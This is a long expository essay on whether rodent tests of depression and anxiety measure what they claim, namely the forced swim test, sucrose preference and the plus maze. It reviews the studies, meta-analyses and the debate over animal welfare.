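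In her early six-page critique for PETA, Trunnell spent at least four pages on whether floating resembles or measures depression, and only two sentences on whether the test predicts which drugs work. She and Carvalho later addressed prediction in their study of company compounds. Pharmacologists saw deeper water and separate scoring as improvements, while Trunnell saw them as evidence that experimenters adjust the test until it gives the results they want. PETA also relies on Molendijk and de Kloet's criticism, but Han notes that they did not call for an end to the test. They wanted researchers to use it to study how animals cope with stress.

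The coping argument may weaken part of the welfare case, because if a floating rat is saving energy, it is probably suffering less than a rat in despair would be. PETA can reply that the swim is frightening anyway, and the rise in stress hormones supports that, but the evidence against "despair" doesn't show that the test is cruel.

The campaign clearly increased publicity about the test. English-language media ran about nine articles a year on it between 1988 and 2017, then 334 in the four years after PETA's first report in November 2018, most of them negative. PETA says it has persuaded 13 large drug companies to stop using the test. Trunnell told Han it was hard to know whether companies had looked at the science or just wanted to avoid bad press, though some had agreed the test was not useful. The withdrawals are therefore weak evidence of what companies think about the test's accuracy.

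Campaigners had less success in New Zealand. In 2019 they petitioned parliament to ban the test, arguing first that it lacked validity. Craig Johnson, a professor of animal welfare science, told the committee that a ban would be hard to define and would complicate regulation. The committee decided that legislation was unnecessary because researchers there seldom used the test, and preferred to educate ethics boards about its disadvantages.

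### The case for keeping the test

The University of Bristol defended using the test to study stress. Its *Forced swim test case study* describes floating as "an adaptive response to not being able to escape." PETA interprets floating in much the same way, but Bristol used this interpretation to support its experiments. The university's *Animals in Science Committee review of the forced swim test* says that Bristol's ethics body reconsidered the work after the 2023 report and concluded that no gentler method in live animals would answer the same questions. In January 2025, Bristol announced that it had stopped using the test because the project was about to end.

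This defense avoids the main scientific objection, since a researcher can measure how the brain responds to inescapable water without deciding what the animal feels. But researchers who use it still have to explain why the stressor should be swimming. NC3Rs points out that 15 minutes of restraint also raises stress hormones in mice, and the Animals in Science Committee found that licence holders did not always explain how a forced swim resembled the stress people experience.

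Others defend the test as a drug screen. Sarah Bailey, a pharmacologist at the University of Bath, told WHYY that it "remains the most well validated test of antidepressant efficacy" and that it has no alternative. Scott Russo, a neuroscientist at Mount Sinai in New York, however, began phasing it out about eight years before the interview and did not think his laboratory had lost much knowledge. In Reardon's *Depression researchers rethink mouse swim test*, Todd Gould at the University of Maryland acknowledges the test's poor record but has found it useful in his own research.

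The test has stayed in use partly because there are few accepted replacements. Marco Bortolato at the University of Florida has proposed one in which mice in a tank learn to climb onto platforms, some of which sink. On the final day every platform sinks, and the researchers count how many the mouse tries before it stops. Chronically stressed mice tried fewer and mice on antidepressants tried more, but Bortolato's team had tested only two drugs. Bailey objected that the method takes days of training and could use more animals for a less well-validated result.

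NC3Rs suggests the sucrose preference test as another possible alternative, because loss of pleasure is a core symptom of depression and a test of it might apply more directly to people. NIMH's warning about the swim test had also covered sucrose preference.

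## Does sucrose preference measure pleasure?

The sucrose preference test avoids one difficulty with the swim test, because the animal has nothing to escape. Researchers give a rat or mouse a bottle of sugar water and a bottle of plain water and measure how much it drinks from each. Healthy rodents strongly prefer the sugar water. If the preference weakens, researchers usually conclude that the animal has anhedonia, a reduced pleasure or interest in things that are normally rewarding. Markov (2022), in *Sucrose Preference Test as a Measure of Anhedonic Behavior*, explains that the test is appealing because a diagnosis of depression requires either anhedonia or depressed mood, and only anhedonia seems possible to assess in an animal.

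### The two-bottle test

Researchers weigh both bottles before and after the test, then calculate how much of the total came from the sucrose bottle:

Sucrose preference (%) = sucrose solution drunk ÷ (sucrose solution drunk + water drunk) × 100

An animal with no preference scores about 50%. In *A computational analysis of mouse behavior in the sucrose preference test*, Verharen, de Jong and colleagues (2023) tested 25 unstressed mice for 12 hours, and the mice averaged about 90%.

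Suppose one rat drinks 8 ml of sucrose solution and 2 ml of water, while another drinks 4 ml and 1 ml. Both score 80% (8 ÷ 10 and 4 ÷ 5), although the second drank half as much sucrose. Using a percentage keeps a large or thirsty rat from seeming especially fond of sugar, but it also hides a general loss of interest in drinking. Some laboratories report the amount of sucrose solution instead. Others subtract water intake from sucrose intake, which would give these rats scores of 6 ml and 3 ml; *Phenotypic Behavioural Effects of Genetic Deletion of the Vesicular Glutamate Transporter 3* uses this method.

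Laboratories also run the test in very different ways. Berrio, Hestehave and Kalliokoski (2024), in *Reliability of sucrose preference testing*, reviewed 132 studies of stressed rats and found tests lasting from 15 minutes to eight days, with sugar concentrations from 0.2 to 30 percent, though 1 percent was by far the most common. Rodents are wary of new tastes, so many laboratories let them try the sugar beforehand. Many animals also favor one side of the cage, so some laboratories swap the bottles partway through. *Steady electrocorticogram characteristics predict specific stress-induced behavioral phenotypes* reports swapping them daily over 48 hours and discarding results that differed by more than half between the two days.

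The same researchers called a rat anhedonic if it scored below 65%, a cut-off that *Update in the methodology of the chronic stress paradigm* also used for mice. In *How Sucrose Preference Is Gained and Lost*, Wulff, Cooper and colleagues (2023) used 70% because it was two to three standard deviations below the average for their unstressed mice. Some animals score low by chance, so if a laboratory uses a cut-off to pick out the low scorers among its stressed animals and compares them with all of its unstressed animals, it will find a difference even if the stress had no effect. In a separate study, Berrio and a colleague concluded that this practice exaggerates the effect of stress.

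### Chronic mild stress

In the early 1980s, Katz and colleagues exposed rats to three weeks of unpredictable stress, including electric shocks, swims at 4°C, heat of 40°C and long periods without food or water. Rats normally drink more when their water is sweet. Willner (2016) recounts in *The chronic mild stress (CMS) model of depression* that the stressed rats did not drink more, and that Katz's group suggested they got less pleasure from the sweetness.

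Willner's group wanted a gentler version, partly because a new British law pressed researchers to minimize animals' stress. At a laboratory meeting in 1986, they imagined everything that might go wrong if "a thoroughly incompetent technician" looked after the animals. Bottles might leak into the bedding, the lights fail, the food run out or the room be noisy. The group then exposed rats to all of these problems for five to nine weeks without a break. They also added the bottle of plain water so they could measure preference as well as intake.

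Over several weeks, the stressed rats drank less of the weak sugar or saccharin solutions and preferred them less. Two to four weeks of treatment with a tricyclic antidepressant restored their preference. Later studies found that single doses did not work, so this model matches the timing of drug response in patients much better than the swim test does. By the end of 2015, researchers had published more than 1,300 papers using chronic mild stress.

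The procedure nevertheless gained a reputation for being hard to reproduce, and it became less reliable even for Willner's group after they moved to another university. *Reliability of the chronic mild stress model of depression* (Willner, 2016) reports a survey of laboratories' experience with the procedure, which 71 of 170 laboratories answered. Of these, 75 percent said the procedure worked reliably, 21 percent said it usually did, and 4 percent could not reproduce the typical effects. Six laboratories in the middle group said that stress reliably produced other supposed signs of depression but not a drop in sucrose drinking. The survey probably makes the procedure look more reliable than it is, because it went only to laboratories that had published results with the procedure, and more than half of them did not reply.

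Berrio and colleagues combined 171 comparisons and found that stressed rats drank, on average, 1.44 standard deviations less of the sweet solution. This effect is large, but the results varied widely, and less precise experiments tended to find larger effects. We would expect this pattern if laboratories left their failures unpublished, though poor study design could also produce it.

The choice of comparison group can determine whether stress appears to reduce sucrose preference. Sequeira-Cordero, Salas-Bastos and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural characterisation of chronic unpredictable stress*, exposed young male rats to 30 days of stress in two experiments. Stress slowed the rats' growth both times, but it never reduced their sucrose preference below that of unstressed rats living in groups. The stressed rats lived alone. One experiment also included rats that lived alone without the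 other stressors, and these had a stronger sucrose preference than either of the other groups. If the researchers had compared the stressed rats only with these isolated rats, as early studies did, they would have concluded that stress caused anhedonia.

### Liking, wanting and learning

Researchers commonly divide reward into liking, wanting and learning. Liking is the pleasure of tasting sugar, wanting is the motivation to get it, and learning includes finding out and remembering which bottle holds it. A problem with any of these could lower an animal's score. For example, a mouse that still enjoys sugar just as much will show little preference if it keeps forgetting which bottle is which.

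The neuroscientist Kent Berridge studies liking through taste reactivity. A researcher puts a solution directly into a rat's mouth through a small tube, so the rat doesn't have to seek it out, and films the rat's face. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their lips at sweet tastes, and gape at bitter ones. Gencturk and Unal note that people and rodents make similar mouth movements when they taste something sweet.

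Berridge, Venier and Robinson used this method in 1989 to test whether pleasure requires dopamine. They gave rats a toxin that destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the parts of the brain most involved in reward. The rats stopped feeding themselves, but their faces still responded normally to sweet and bitter tastes. In 2003, Cannon and Palmiter studied genetically altered mice that could not make dopamine. These mice drank less often than normal mice but still preferred sweet solutions to water. An animal with very little motivation can therefore have a normal sucrose preference, because the percentage does not depend on how much it drinks.

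People with Parkinson's disease, who lose dopamine cells, give similar results. Many have anhedonia, yet Markov cites studies in which they found sugar as pleasant as other people did. A change in sucrose preference after an experiment on dopamine cells, such as the one by Tye and colleagues described earlier, may therefore not reflect a change in pleasure. Facial reactions are better evidence of liking than the bottle test, but a lip lick could be a reflex that involves no feeling of pleasure.

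An animal that becomes less likely to choose sugar over water in the bottle test may enjoy sugar less, be less motivated to seek it or have trouble finding it. The test alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Do people with depression enjoy sugar?

In a common human version of the sucrose test, people taste solutions with up to 40 percent sucrose, hold each one in their mouths for five seconds, spit it out and rate its pleasantness. *A Review of Translational Behavioral Assays in Depression Research* describes a study in which depressed patients liked the solutions about as much as other people did, although they needed more sugar to notice the sweetness. People who reported less physical pleasure in general tended to find the sugar less pleasant, whether or not they were depressed.

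Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Taste dysfunction as a predictor of depression in schizophrenia*, pooled four studies of sucrose pleasantness with 222 participants in total. On average, depressed people liked sucrose 0.53 standard deviations less, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.11 less to 0.05 more. The difference was therefore not statistically significant, though the estimate is too imprecise to show that depressed people enjoy sugar normally.

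Ratings also don't always match facial expressions. In *Factors Affecting Consumer Food Preferences*, 40 people with depression and 40 without gave sweet tastes similar ratings, but face-reading software detected 78 percent less happiness in the expressions of the depressed group. That group also looked less happy when tasting sour and salty things, so they may have shown less expression overall rather than enjoyed the sweetness less.

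If depressed people enjoy sugar normally, a rat that has lost its preference for sugar doesn't closely resemble them. The rat could still have a general problem with reward, but researchers would need to show this with rewards other than sugar. Willner argues that they have. In several studies, chronic mild stress made rats less responsive to electrical stimulation of the brain's reward areas and less likely to return to places where they had received food or drugs. These results don't depend on taste, so they would be strong evidence of a general problem, but not every laboratory has found them. Markov cites experiments in which stress reduced sucrose drinking but left responses to brain stimulation unchanged.

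Willner also questions whether the human and rodent tests are comparable. A sugar drink is probably a bigger event for a rat in a bare cage than a taste test is for a person. Rats may also rely more on smell, and in some studies depressed people enjoyed smells less even when they enjoyed sweet tastes normally. Both replies are plausible, but they make it harder to use sugar drinking in rats as a guide to anhedonia in people.

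Another difference is that people in a taste test don't have to seek out the sugar. Gencturk and Unal point out that the human test measures mainly liking, while the bottle test also involves wanting, and they call for a human version that includes wanting. With such a test, patients and stressed rats might prove more alike than they seem, if both still like sugar but seek it less. That would make the bottle test more relevant to depression, though not as a measure of pleasure.

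Human results averaged over all patients could also miss a loss of pleasure in some of them. Markov cites an estimate that only 37 percent of people with depression have anhedonia. However, at least one study of anhedonic patients found no change in their response to sweet tastes (Scheggi, 2024, *Still controversial issues on assessing anhedonia in experimental modeling of depression*).

### Hunger, thirst and body weight

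The traditional test lasts only an hour, so laboratories often withhold food or water beforehand to make sure the animals drink enough to measure. Berrio and colleagues found that laboratories did this for more than 12 hours in about 74 percent of 860 rat studies, and didn't do it at all in only 12 percent. Researchers using mice do it too. In *Identification and functional characterization of plasma exosomal miR-618 as a novel biomarker*, mice went without food and water for 24 hours before the test.

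A thirsty animal may drink from whichever bottle it reaches first, and a hungry one may want sugar for its calories. Many stress procedures include periods without food or water, so hunger and thirst can affect stressed animals more than unstressed ones. Stressed rats therefore often weigh less by the test, and smaller rats tend to drink less. In 1995 Matthews and colleagues found that the effect of stress on sucrose drinking disappeared once they corrected for body weight.

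The same group then separated food deprivation from the other stressors in *Chronic mild stress and sucrose consumption* (Forbes et al., 1996). Some rats went through the full six-week procedure, some went without food at the scheduled times but had no other stressors, some had every stressor except food deprivation, and some had no stress. Only the two groups that went without food lost weight and drank less sucrose. Wet bedding and the other stressors seemed to make no difference, at least in this experiment.

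Willner replied that many other studies had found reduced sucrose drinking in rats that did not lose weight, including some studies that left food and water deprivation out of the stress procedure. Antidepressants also restore sucrose drinking but usually not weight, which is hard to explain if low weight caused the reduction. Willner added that the critics' rats weighed over 20 percent less than unstressed rats, so the extreme weight loss might itself have been stressful. These replies make it unlikely that weight explains the whole effect.

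The review by Berrio and colleagues partly supports both sides. They included only experiments in which rats went without food or water for no more than six hours before the test, and most of the rats were not deprived at all. Stress still reduced how much sweet solution the rats drank. But the effect was less than half as large when laboratories used saccharin, which has no calories, and it was also smaller when they corrected sucrose intake for body weight. This suggests that hunger or metabolism accounts for part of the usual result.

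Neither comparison is conclusive. Only 14 experiments used saccharin, and Berrio and colleagues acknowledge that rats might like the usual saccharin solution so much that stress has less influence on their choice. Five experiments reported both preference and weight-corrected intake for the same rats, and the size of the effect did not differ between the two measures.

Berrio and colleagues then added studies with longer deprivation and found that each extra hour was associated with an effect about 0.03 standard deviations larger. Five hours without food or water corresponded to about as large an increase (0.15) as a week of stress (0.13). They conclude that deprivation artificially inflates the effect, but this goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because laboratories that withhold food for longer may also differ in other ways. The length of deprivation explained only about 3 percent of the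 variation between experiments, so it can't be the main reason that laboratories get different results. Still, laboratories have little reason to keep depriving rats and mice, which will drink sugar water anyway.

Stress might also make sugar harder to taste. *A Review of Translational Behavioral Assays in Depression Research* reports that mice responded less to sweet tastes after ten days of attacks by other mice, even when they had only five seconds to sample each taste. According to Markov, estimates of the weakest sugar solution that rats can tell from water range from 0.08 to 0.5 percent, so the usual 1 percent solution may not taste very sweet to some animals. Laboratories could check for this by repeating the test with a stronger solution. If the preference returned to normal, the animals would more likely have trouble tasting sugar than enjoying it.

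### Recording individual licks

Weighing the bottles measures only total intake, but electrical sensors can record every lick. Verharen and colleagues counted licks less than five seconds apart as one visit to a bottle. Their unstressed mice visited the sucrose bottle more often than the water bottle and licked more on each visit. Over the 12 hours, the mice gradually shifted towards the sucrose bottle, as expected if they had to learn which bottle held sucrose.

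To separate learning from liking, the researchers fitted a mathematical model to each mouse's visits. In simplified form, the model gives each bottle an estimated value and updates it after each visit:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

Here α is the mouse's learning rate, and the mouse becomes more likely to choose the bottle with the higher value. A second number, ρ, is the value of sucrose relative to water. Suppose that two mice enjoy sucrose equally, with a reward of 1, and that both start with an estimate of 0. After ten visits, a mouse with a learning rate of 0.1 has an estimate of 0.65, while a mouse with a learning rate of 0.02 has an estimate of only 0.18. In a short test, the slow learner would look anhedonic. (These numbers are invented.)

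In simulations based on the real mice, differences in ρ explained 8 percent of the variation in how often mice chose sucrose in a two-hour test, but 39 percent in a 12-hour test. With the bottles swapped about every two hours, ρ never explained more than 10 percent, because the simulated mice had to keep relearning where the sucrose was.

Berrio and colleagues count swapping the bottles as a safeguard against side habits and criticize the field because only 16 percent of studies clearly did it during the test. Verharen and colleagues, however, recommend not swapping them. As a compromise, laboratories could put the sucrose on the left for half the animals in each group and on the right for the other half, then leave the bottles in place. Side habits would still affect individual scores but should roughly cancel out in the group averages.

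Verharen's group next applied the model to mice exposed to four weeks of mild stress. Sucrose preference was weaker in both sexes, but ρ fell only in males. The stressed females drank less overall, which may have given them too little experience to learn which bottle was better. After four hours of restraint, males had a normal preference, but judging by the model, they valued sucrose more and learned more slowly, and the two changes canceled out.

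ρ, which the researchers call a "hedonia parameter," measures how much more a mouse values sucrose than water at the time, not pleasure directly. It rose when they made the water bitter, although the sucrose had not changed, and fell when they gave the mice food during the test, so it depends partly on how hungry the mouse is.

Wulff and colleagues also recorded licks but reached a different conclusion, that chronic stress had reduced reward seeking without making sugar less pleasant. They restrained mice for four hours a day for two to three weeks while exposing them to loud noise, flashing lights and the smell of fox urine. Half of the 16 males then had a sucrose preference below 70%. These males still licked more per visit at the sucrose bottle than at the water bottle, which suggests that they still liked the taste. But they no longer started more visits at the sucrose bottle than at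 the water bottle, or returned to it more often after a break.

The two groups used different kinds of stress and different tests. Verharen's mice had no earlier experience with the bottles and drank in an unfamiliar chamber without food, while Wulff's had practiced with the bottles in their home cages and had food available. Calories also seemed to matter less to Wulff's mice, which kept their preference on half rations and liked a calorie-free sweetener even more than sucrose. It isn't clear which of these differences explains the disagreement. But both groups found that a mouse can lose its sucrose preference without liking sugar any less.

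### Working for a reward

Researchers can get a more direct measure of wanting by making the animal work for a reward. In a progressive ratio test, a rat presses a lever for sugar pellets, and the number of presses required for each pellet keeps rising. The point at which the rat gives up is called its breaking point. In effort-choice tasks, the animal chooses between a small reward that is easy to get and a larger one that takes more work.

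Scheggi recommends such tasks partly because people can do them too, usually by pressing keys for money. Depressed patients tend to have lower breaking points than other people, and stressed rats with low breaking points release less dopamine in a brain region involved in motivation. These results match more closely between species than those of the sugar tests, although money and sugar pellets are very different rewards.

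Effort tests and bottle tests don't always give matching results. Markov cites an experiment in which chronic mild stress made rats drink less sucrose but did not reduce how hard the same rats would work for a reward. If the bottle test measured a general loss of interest in rewards, these rats should have given up sooner. Effort tests also share some of the bottle test's weaknesses. Hungry rats have higher breaking points, so a laboratory that finds a change in breaking point after stress still has to rule out a change in appetite.

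## Do the tests of rodent anxiety measure one thing?

Researchers who study anxiety often treat several quick tests as interchangeable. The best known are the open field, the light-dark box and the elevated plus maze. In each, a researcher puts a rat or mouse in an unfamiliar place with exposed and sheltered areas and records where it goes for a few minutes. An animal that keeps to the sheltered areas counts as more anxious. If the tests all measure anxiety, a treatment that changes the result of one should change the results of the others in the same direction, and an animal that seems anxious in one should seem anxious in the others.

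### How the tests work

The open field, which dates from the 1930s, is a walled arena, usually square and brightly lit. Researchers first counted rats' droppings in it to judge how timid the rats were, but most now track the animal's movements. Rodents tend to stay close to the walls (thigmotaxis), which probably protects them from predators in the wild. According to Gencturk and Unal, researchers came to treat this as a sign of anxiety because rodents did it more after foot shocks. Researchers treat time in the center as a sign of calm. Laboratories also use the total distance an animal covers to measure general activity, including when they check swim-test results.

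The light-dark box has a small dark compartment joined by a passage to a lit one twice its size. Crawley and Goodwin, who designed it to detect benzodiazepines, counted how often the animal moved between the two. That count depended heavily on how active the animal was and on the time of day, so later researchers timed how long it stayed in the light.

The elevated plus maze is a cross-shaped platform about 50 cm above the floor, with two opposite arms walled and the other two open. The researcher puts the animal in the central square and records how often it enters each kind of arm and how long it stays there. Behavior in the central square is hard to interpret because the animal is in neither kind of arm. The elevated zero maze has no central square, since it is a ring with two walled and two open quarters.

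*To Approach or Avoid* (La-Vu, Tobias and colleagues, 2020) explains that such tests use an approach-avoidance conflict, in which the urge to explore a new place competes with the urge to avoid danger. A rat that goes out onto an open arm might find food, but it might also meet a predator. Anxiety should make the rat more likely to stay behind the walls, and an anxiolytic should make it more willing to go out.

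### Why researchers use ratios

A restless animal enters every part of the maze more often, so the number of open-arm entries alone is a poor measure of anxiety. Suppose an untreated rat enters the open arms 6 times and the closed arms 14 times, which makes its open-arm share 30 percent. A stimulant that doubled its activity would produce 12 open and 28 closed entries, but the share would still be 30 percent. If an anxiolytic instead produced 10 entries of each kind, the total would stay at 20 while the share rose to 50 percent.

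Something like the stimulant case does occur. *Effects of caffeine or RX821002 in rats with a neonatal ventral hippocampal lesion* reports that caffeine seemed to increase the lesioned rats' entries into both kinds of arm, and suggests that they were simply moving more.

The share of entries made into open arms has its own weaknesses. A sedated mouse that enters one open arm and one closed arm scores 50 percent, the same as a lively mouse that enters each kind ten times, so researchers need to report the number of entries as well. The share also corrects only for changes in activity that affect all the arms equally. A drug that made animals more curious about exposed places would raise it even if they were just as anxious as before.

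### Validation with drugs

Handley and Mithani (1984), in *Effects of alpha-adrenoceptor agonists and antagonists*, tested an elevated X-shaped maze with drugs expected to reduce or increase anxiety. Diazepam and a barbiturate raised the proportion of entries into open arms. The convulsant picrotoxin and the stress hormone ACTH lowered it, as did yohimbine, which blocks a noradrenaline receptor.

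A year later Pellow, Chopin, File and Briley (1985) published the study that established the plus maze, *Validation of open:closed arm entries in an elevated plus-maze*. They first checked that rats find the open arms unpleasant. Rats confined to an open arm showed more signs of fear and had higher corticosterone levels than rats confined to a closed one. The researchers then tested a range of drugs. The benzodiazepines diazepam and chlordiazepoxide increased the share of entries into the open arms and of time spent there, while drugs that make people anxious, including yohimbine and caffeine, reduced both. Antidepressants and major tranquilizers had no specific effect.

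This validation was more thorough than the swim test's, because the drugs moved the score in both directions and the hormone measurements did not depend on where the rats chose to go. But the drugs that reduced anxiety covered a narrow range. Pellow and File (1986), in *Anxiolytic and anxiogenic drug effects on exploratory activity in an elevated plus-maze*, tested newer compounds for further support, but chose ones thought to act on the same receptor complex as benzodiazepines. As with monoamines in the swim test, a measure validated mainly on drugs with one mechanism may detect few drugs that work in other ways.

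The result with antidepressants also looks worse now than in 1985, when it suggested that the maze could distinguish anxiety drugs from other psychiatric drugs. Doctors now treat anxiety disorders first with SSRIs and related antidepressants that also act on noradrenaline, so a test that does not respond to antidepressants misses the main treatments for the condition it is supposed to measure.

### Results with other anxiety drugs

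Rosso, Wirz and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability of Mouse Behavioural Tests of Anxiety*, collected 2,476 results from 814 papers on mice. The papers covered 25 drugs that doctors use for anxiety and 17 measures from nine tests. The table shows how often two of the drugs produced a statistically significant change in the direction expected of an anxiolytic. In the last test, a hungry mouse has to cross a bright, unfamiliar arena to reach food.

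| Measure | Diazepam | Fluoxetine (an SSRI) |
|---|---|---|
| Plus maze, time in open arms | 84% of 413 results | 23% of 35 |
| Plus maze, entries into open arms | 82% of 221 | 21% of 14 |
| Light-dark box, time in the light | 80% of 142 | 50% of 10 |
| Open field, time in the center | 59% of 37 | 30% of 27 |
| Novelty-suppressed feeding, delay before eating | 67% of 3 | 19% of 21 |

Buspirone, which relieves anxiety by acting on a serotonin receptor, increased open-arm time in only 34 percent of 32 results. Rosso and colleagues concluded that only two of the 17 measures, time in the open arms and time in the light, reliably detected drugs other than diazepam. The journal version, *Reliability of common mouse behavioural tests of anxiety* (2022), also endorsed only two measures. Much of the evidence for even these two comes from benzodiazepines, and Rosso's group thought the findings supported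 an old suspicion that the tests are "benzodiazepines tests." They also mention a proposal that benzodiazepines weaken impulse control. If so, a mouse might walk onto an open arm because it is less able to stop itself, even though it feels as anxious as before.

Despite the low success rate for fluoxetine, *The effect of SSRIs on unconditioned anxiety*, a meta-analysis, found that SSRIs reduced anxiety-like behavior in the plus maze by 0.47 standard deviations on average (95 percent interval 0.27 to 0.67). An experiment with ten animals in each group would detect a true effect of that size only about one time in six. Counting significant results, as Rosso and colleagues did, therefore makes a test look insensitive partly because the experiments were small.

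However, the effect of SSRIs also varied widely between experiments. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the spread that the meta-analysis estimated, SSRIs would make animals look more anxious in about three experiments out of ten. SSRIs worked better in stressed animals than in healthy ones, which could explain some of the variation. This difference would make medical sense, since a drug that treats an anxiety disorder may have little to correct in a healthy mouse.

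For all drugs combined, Rosso and colleagues found an average effect on open-arm time of 2.13 standard deviations, which is very large by the standards of human psychology. They attribute effects of this size to how similar laboratory mice are. Their most extreme example is a study in which untreated mice spent 124 seconds in the open arms and mice on diazepam spent 207 seconds, a difference of 40.6 standard deviations. For that to be right, the standard deviation within each group would have to be only about two seconds. That is hard to believe of mice exploring a maze, and a reporting error seems more likely.

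Diazepam may be less dependable than its 84 percent success rate suggests. *Diazepam causes sedative rather than anxiolytic effects in C57BL/6J mice* describes experiments on 234 male and female mice of this widely used strain, usually with more than 20 per dose group. No dose made them explore the open arms more. Laboratories may leave such failures unpublished, as with standard antidepressants in the swim test.

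Newer kinds of treatment have not produced clearer results. Psilocybin can relieve anxiety in people, but The Transmitter's *Psychedelics research in rodents has a behavior problem* (2026) reports that in a study by five laboratories, it temporarily made mice avoid open areas and had no lasting effect.

### Anxiety or activity in the open field?

A mouse that crosses more squares marked on the floor of the open field could be less anxious or just more active. Diazepam makes the count harder to interpret because it calms mice at low doses and sedates them at high ones. In *Evidence of HARKing in mouse behavioural tests of anxiety*, Rosso, Herrera and colleagues (2024) examined 151 results for the number of squares crossed by mice given no more than 2 mg/kg of diazepam. The number rose in 85 results and fell in 66.

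Researchers' descriptions of what the test measured depended on the result. Among results reported with a reason for using the test, researchers described the count as a measure of anxiety in 28 of the 49 that showed an increase, and as a measure of activity in 51 of the 55 that showed a decrease. They also described diazepam to suit the result. Across the open field and the holeboard, a test that counts how often a mouse dips its head into holes in the floor, they called diazepam a standard anxiolytic in 42 of 46 cases when the count rose, and a standard sedative in 35 of 42 when it fell. None of the 206 papers described diazepam's effect as unexpected.

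The most likely explanation is that many researchers settled on a prediction after seeing the data, a practice called HARKing ("hypothesizing after the results are known"). Laboratories might also have left unexpected results unpublished. Rosso and colleagues estimated that, without any such publication bias, 80 percent of the researchers who stated what diazepam should do in the open field had HARKed. If 30 percent of researchers withheld results that contradicted their predictions, the estimate fell to 72 percent. Both figures exclude the many papers that made no clear prediction. If none of the researchers behind those papers HARKed, the overall rate could be as low as 21 to 34 percent. Differences in dose are unlikely to explain the pattern, because it was much the same when the analysis included only doses of 1 mg.

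If researchers interpret an increase in the number of squares mice cross after diazepam as relief from anxiety, and a decrease as sedation, neither result can show that the open field test fails to measure anxiety.

### Do the measures agree?

The most direct check is to give the same animals several tests and see whether the ones that seem most anxious in one also seem most anxious in the others. With many measures, researchers often use factor analysis. They calculate the correlation between each pair of scores across animals, then look for groups of scores that rise and fall together. Each group suggests an underlying factor, which the researchers name. If time in the open arms, the center and the light all belonged to one factor and distance traveled belonged to another, the tests would seem to share something other than activity.

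In an early study, Pellow and colleagues put rats in a holeboard immediately before the plus maze and found that their behavior in the maze was not clearly correlated with their head-dipping or activity in the holeboard. Two years later, a factor analysis of undrugged mice in the same two tests found three uncorrelated factors, which the researcher interpreted as anxiety, directed exploration and locomotion. This is decent evidence that mice do not avoid the open arms merely because they are inactive or incurious. But a holeboard is mainly a test of exploration, so the analysis could not show that the plus maze shares its anxiety factor with the open field or the light-dark box, and the factor might reflect only a dislike of the plus maze.

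Comparisons between anxiety tests have been less consistent. *Evaluation of the elevated plus-maze and open-field tests* (2002) describes their results as often contradictory, and suggests that laboratories choose and analyze their measures differently. The study compared two strains of mice on 28 measures, 15 from the plus maze and 13 from the open field. If 28 measures were independent, a treatment that did nothing would still produce at least one significant result 76 percent of the time (1 − 0.95²⁸). Measures from the same few minutes of behavior overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but a laboratory that decides afterwards which ones represent anxiety would still have many chances to find a false positive.

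One drug can also make mice seem less anxious by one measure and more anxious by another. In the study of 234 mice, diazepam reduced stretch-attend postures, in which a mouse keeps still and stretches its upper body forward to sniff at a new area. Researchers regard these postures as a way of assessing risk, so the reduction suggested less anxiety. At the highest dose, however, mice also tended to explore the open arms less, which would normally suggest more anxiety. That dose impaired their movement, so sedation may explain the second result. Lower doses reduced the postures without increasing exploration of the open arms. Either the drug calmed the mice and the standard score did not reflect this, or the drug affected the postures without calming them.

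The two measures can also interfere with each other. Gencturk and Unal point out that a mouse with more than half its body in an open arm may seem relaxed when it is leaning out from a closed arm to check for danger. A laboratory that scores only the animal's position could count this cautious behavior as low anxiety.

### The second visit

A plus maze works as intended only once per animal. In mice, a single earlier visit without any drug weakened the effect of chlordiazepoxide, and in rats a benzodiazepine's effect can disappear completely. Researchers call this one-trial tolerance, but it comes from experience of the maze, and the animals need not have had the drug before.

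Untreated animals also behave differently on a second visit. *Variation in the onset of CO2-induced anxiety in female Sprague Dawley rats* notes that open-arm behavior changes between the first and second visits but not after that. Each rat in the study therefore made two visits before being tested with midazolam, another benzodiazepine. This made the baseline steadier, but it meant testing the drug when benzodiazepines may have lost their effect.

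The shape of the maze seems to matter too. Tucker and McCabe (2017), in *Behavior of Male and Female C57BL/6J Mice*, tested mice five times, either daily or weekly, in a zero maze or a plus maze. Mice in the two mazes covered the same distance on the first visit, but over repeated visits their behavior was more consistent in the zero maze.

One explanation for the second-visit effect is that the mouse no longer has a conflict between exploring the open arms and avoiding them. After five minutes in the maze, it knows that they lead nowhere, so it has little reason to explore them again, even if a benzodiazepine makes it less worried about them. Another possibility is that the first visit leaves the mouse with a more specific fear of the open arms that benzodiazepines do not relieve. On either account, the same measure reflects different things on the two visits.

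This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to measure a stable trait. Psychologists check a questionnaire for anxious personality by giving it to the same people twice and seeing whether those who scored high the first time do so again. Researchers can also compare animals' scores on two visits to the plus maze, but a low correlation would be ambiguous because the second visit may not test the same thing as the first. Rosemary Bagot, a neuroscientist at McGill University, told The Transmitter that simple behavioral tests are a "one-shot deal" because animals respond to novelty. She favors training animals on more complex tasks, which provide far more data from each animal.

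Critics cited by Gencturk and Unal argue that the tests measure temporary state anxiety, while anxiety disorders have more to do with lasting trait anxiety. The original validation could not have settled this, because a dose of diazepam wears off within hours or days, so its effect in the maze shows only that the score responds to a temporary change. Researchers who use the maze to claim that a mutation produces an anxious mouse need other evidence that the difference lasts.

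### Curiosity, preference and caution

Animals might enter the open arms out of curiosity rather than calm. Gencturk and Unal suggest measuring novelty-seeking separately, which would help if it turned out to explain the differences between groups. The early factor analysis is some evidence against this explanation, since exploration in the holeboard formed a factor of its own. But an animal's interest in exploring holes may differ from its interest in exploring open, elevated places, so the holeboard may not measure the kind of curiosity that matters here.

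Ennaceur has raised a more basic objection, that rodents simply prefer dark, enclosed places. If so, a mouse in a closed arm may feel no more conflict than a person who chooses to sit in the shade. Rats confined to open arms have high corticosterone, which shows that being there is stressful, but not that a rat in a closed arm is worrying about it. Tests that punish a rewarded action create a more obvious conflict. In the Vogel test, for example, a thirsty rat gets a mild shock when it drinks. But few laboratories use these tests, because they are demanding to run and detect only a limited range of anxiolytics.

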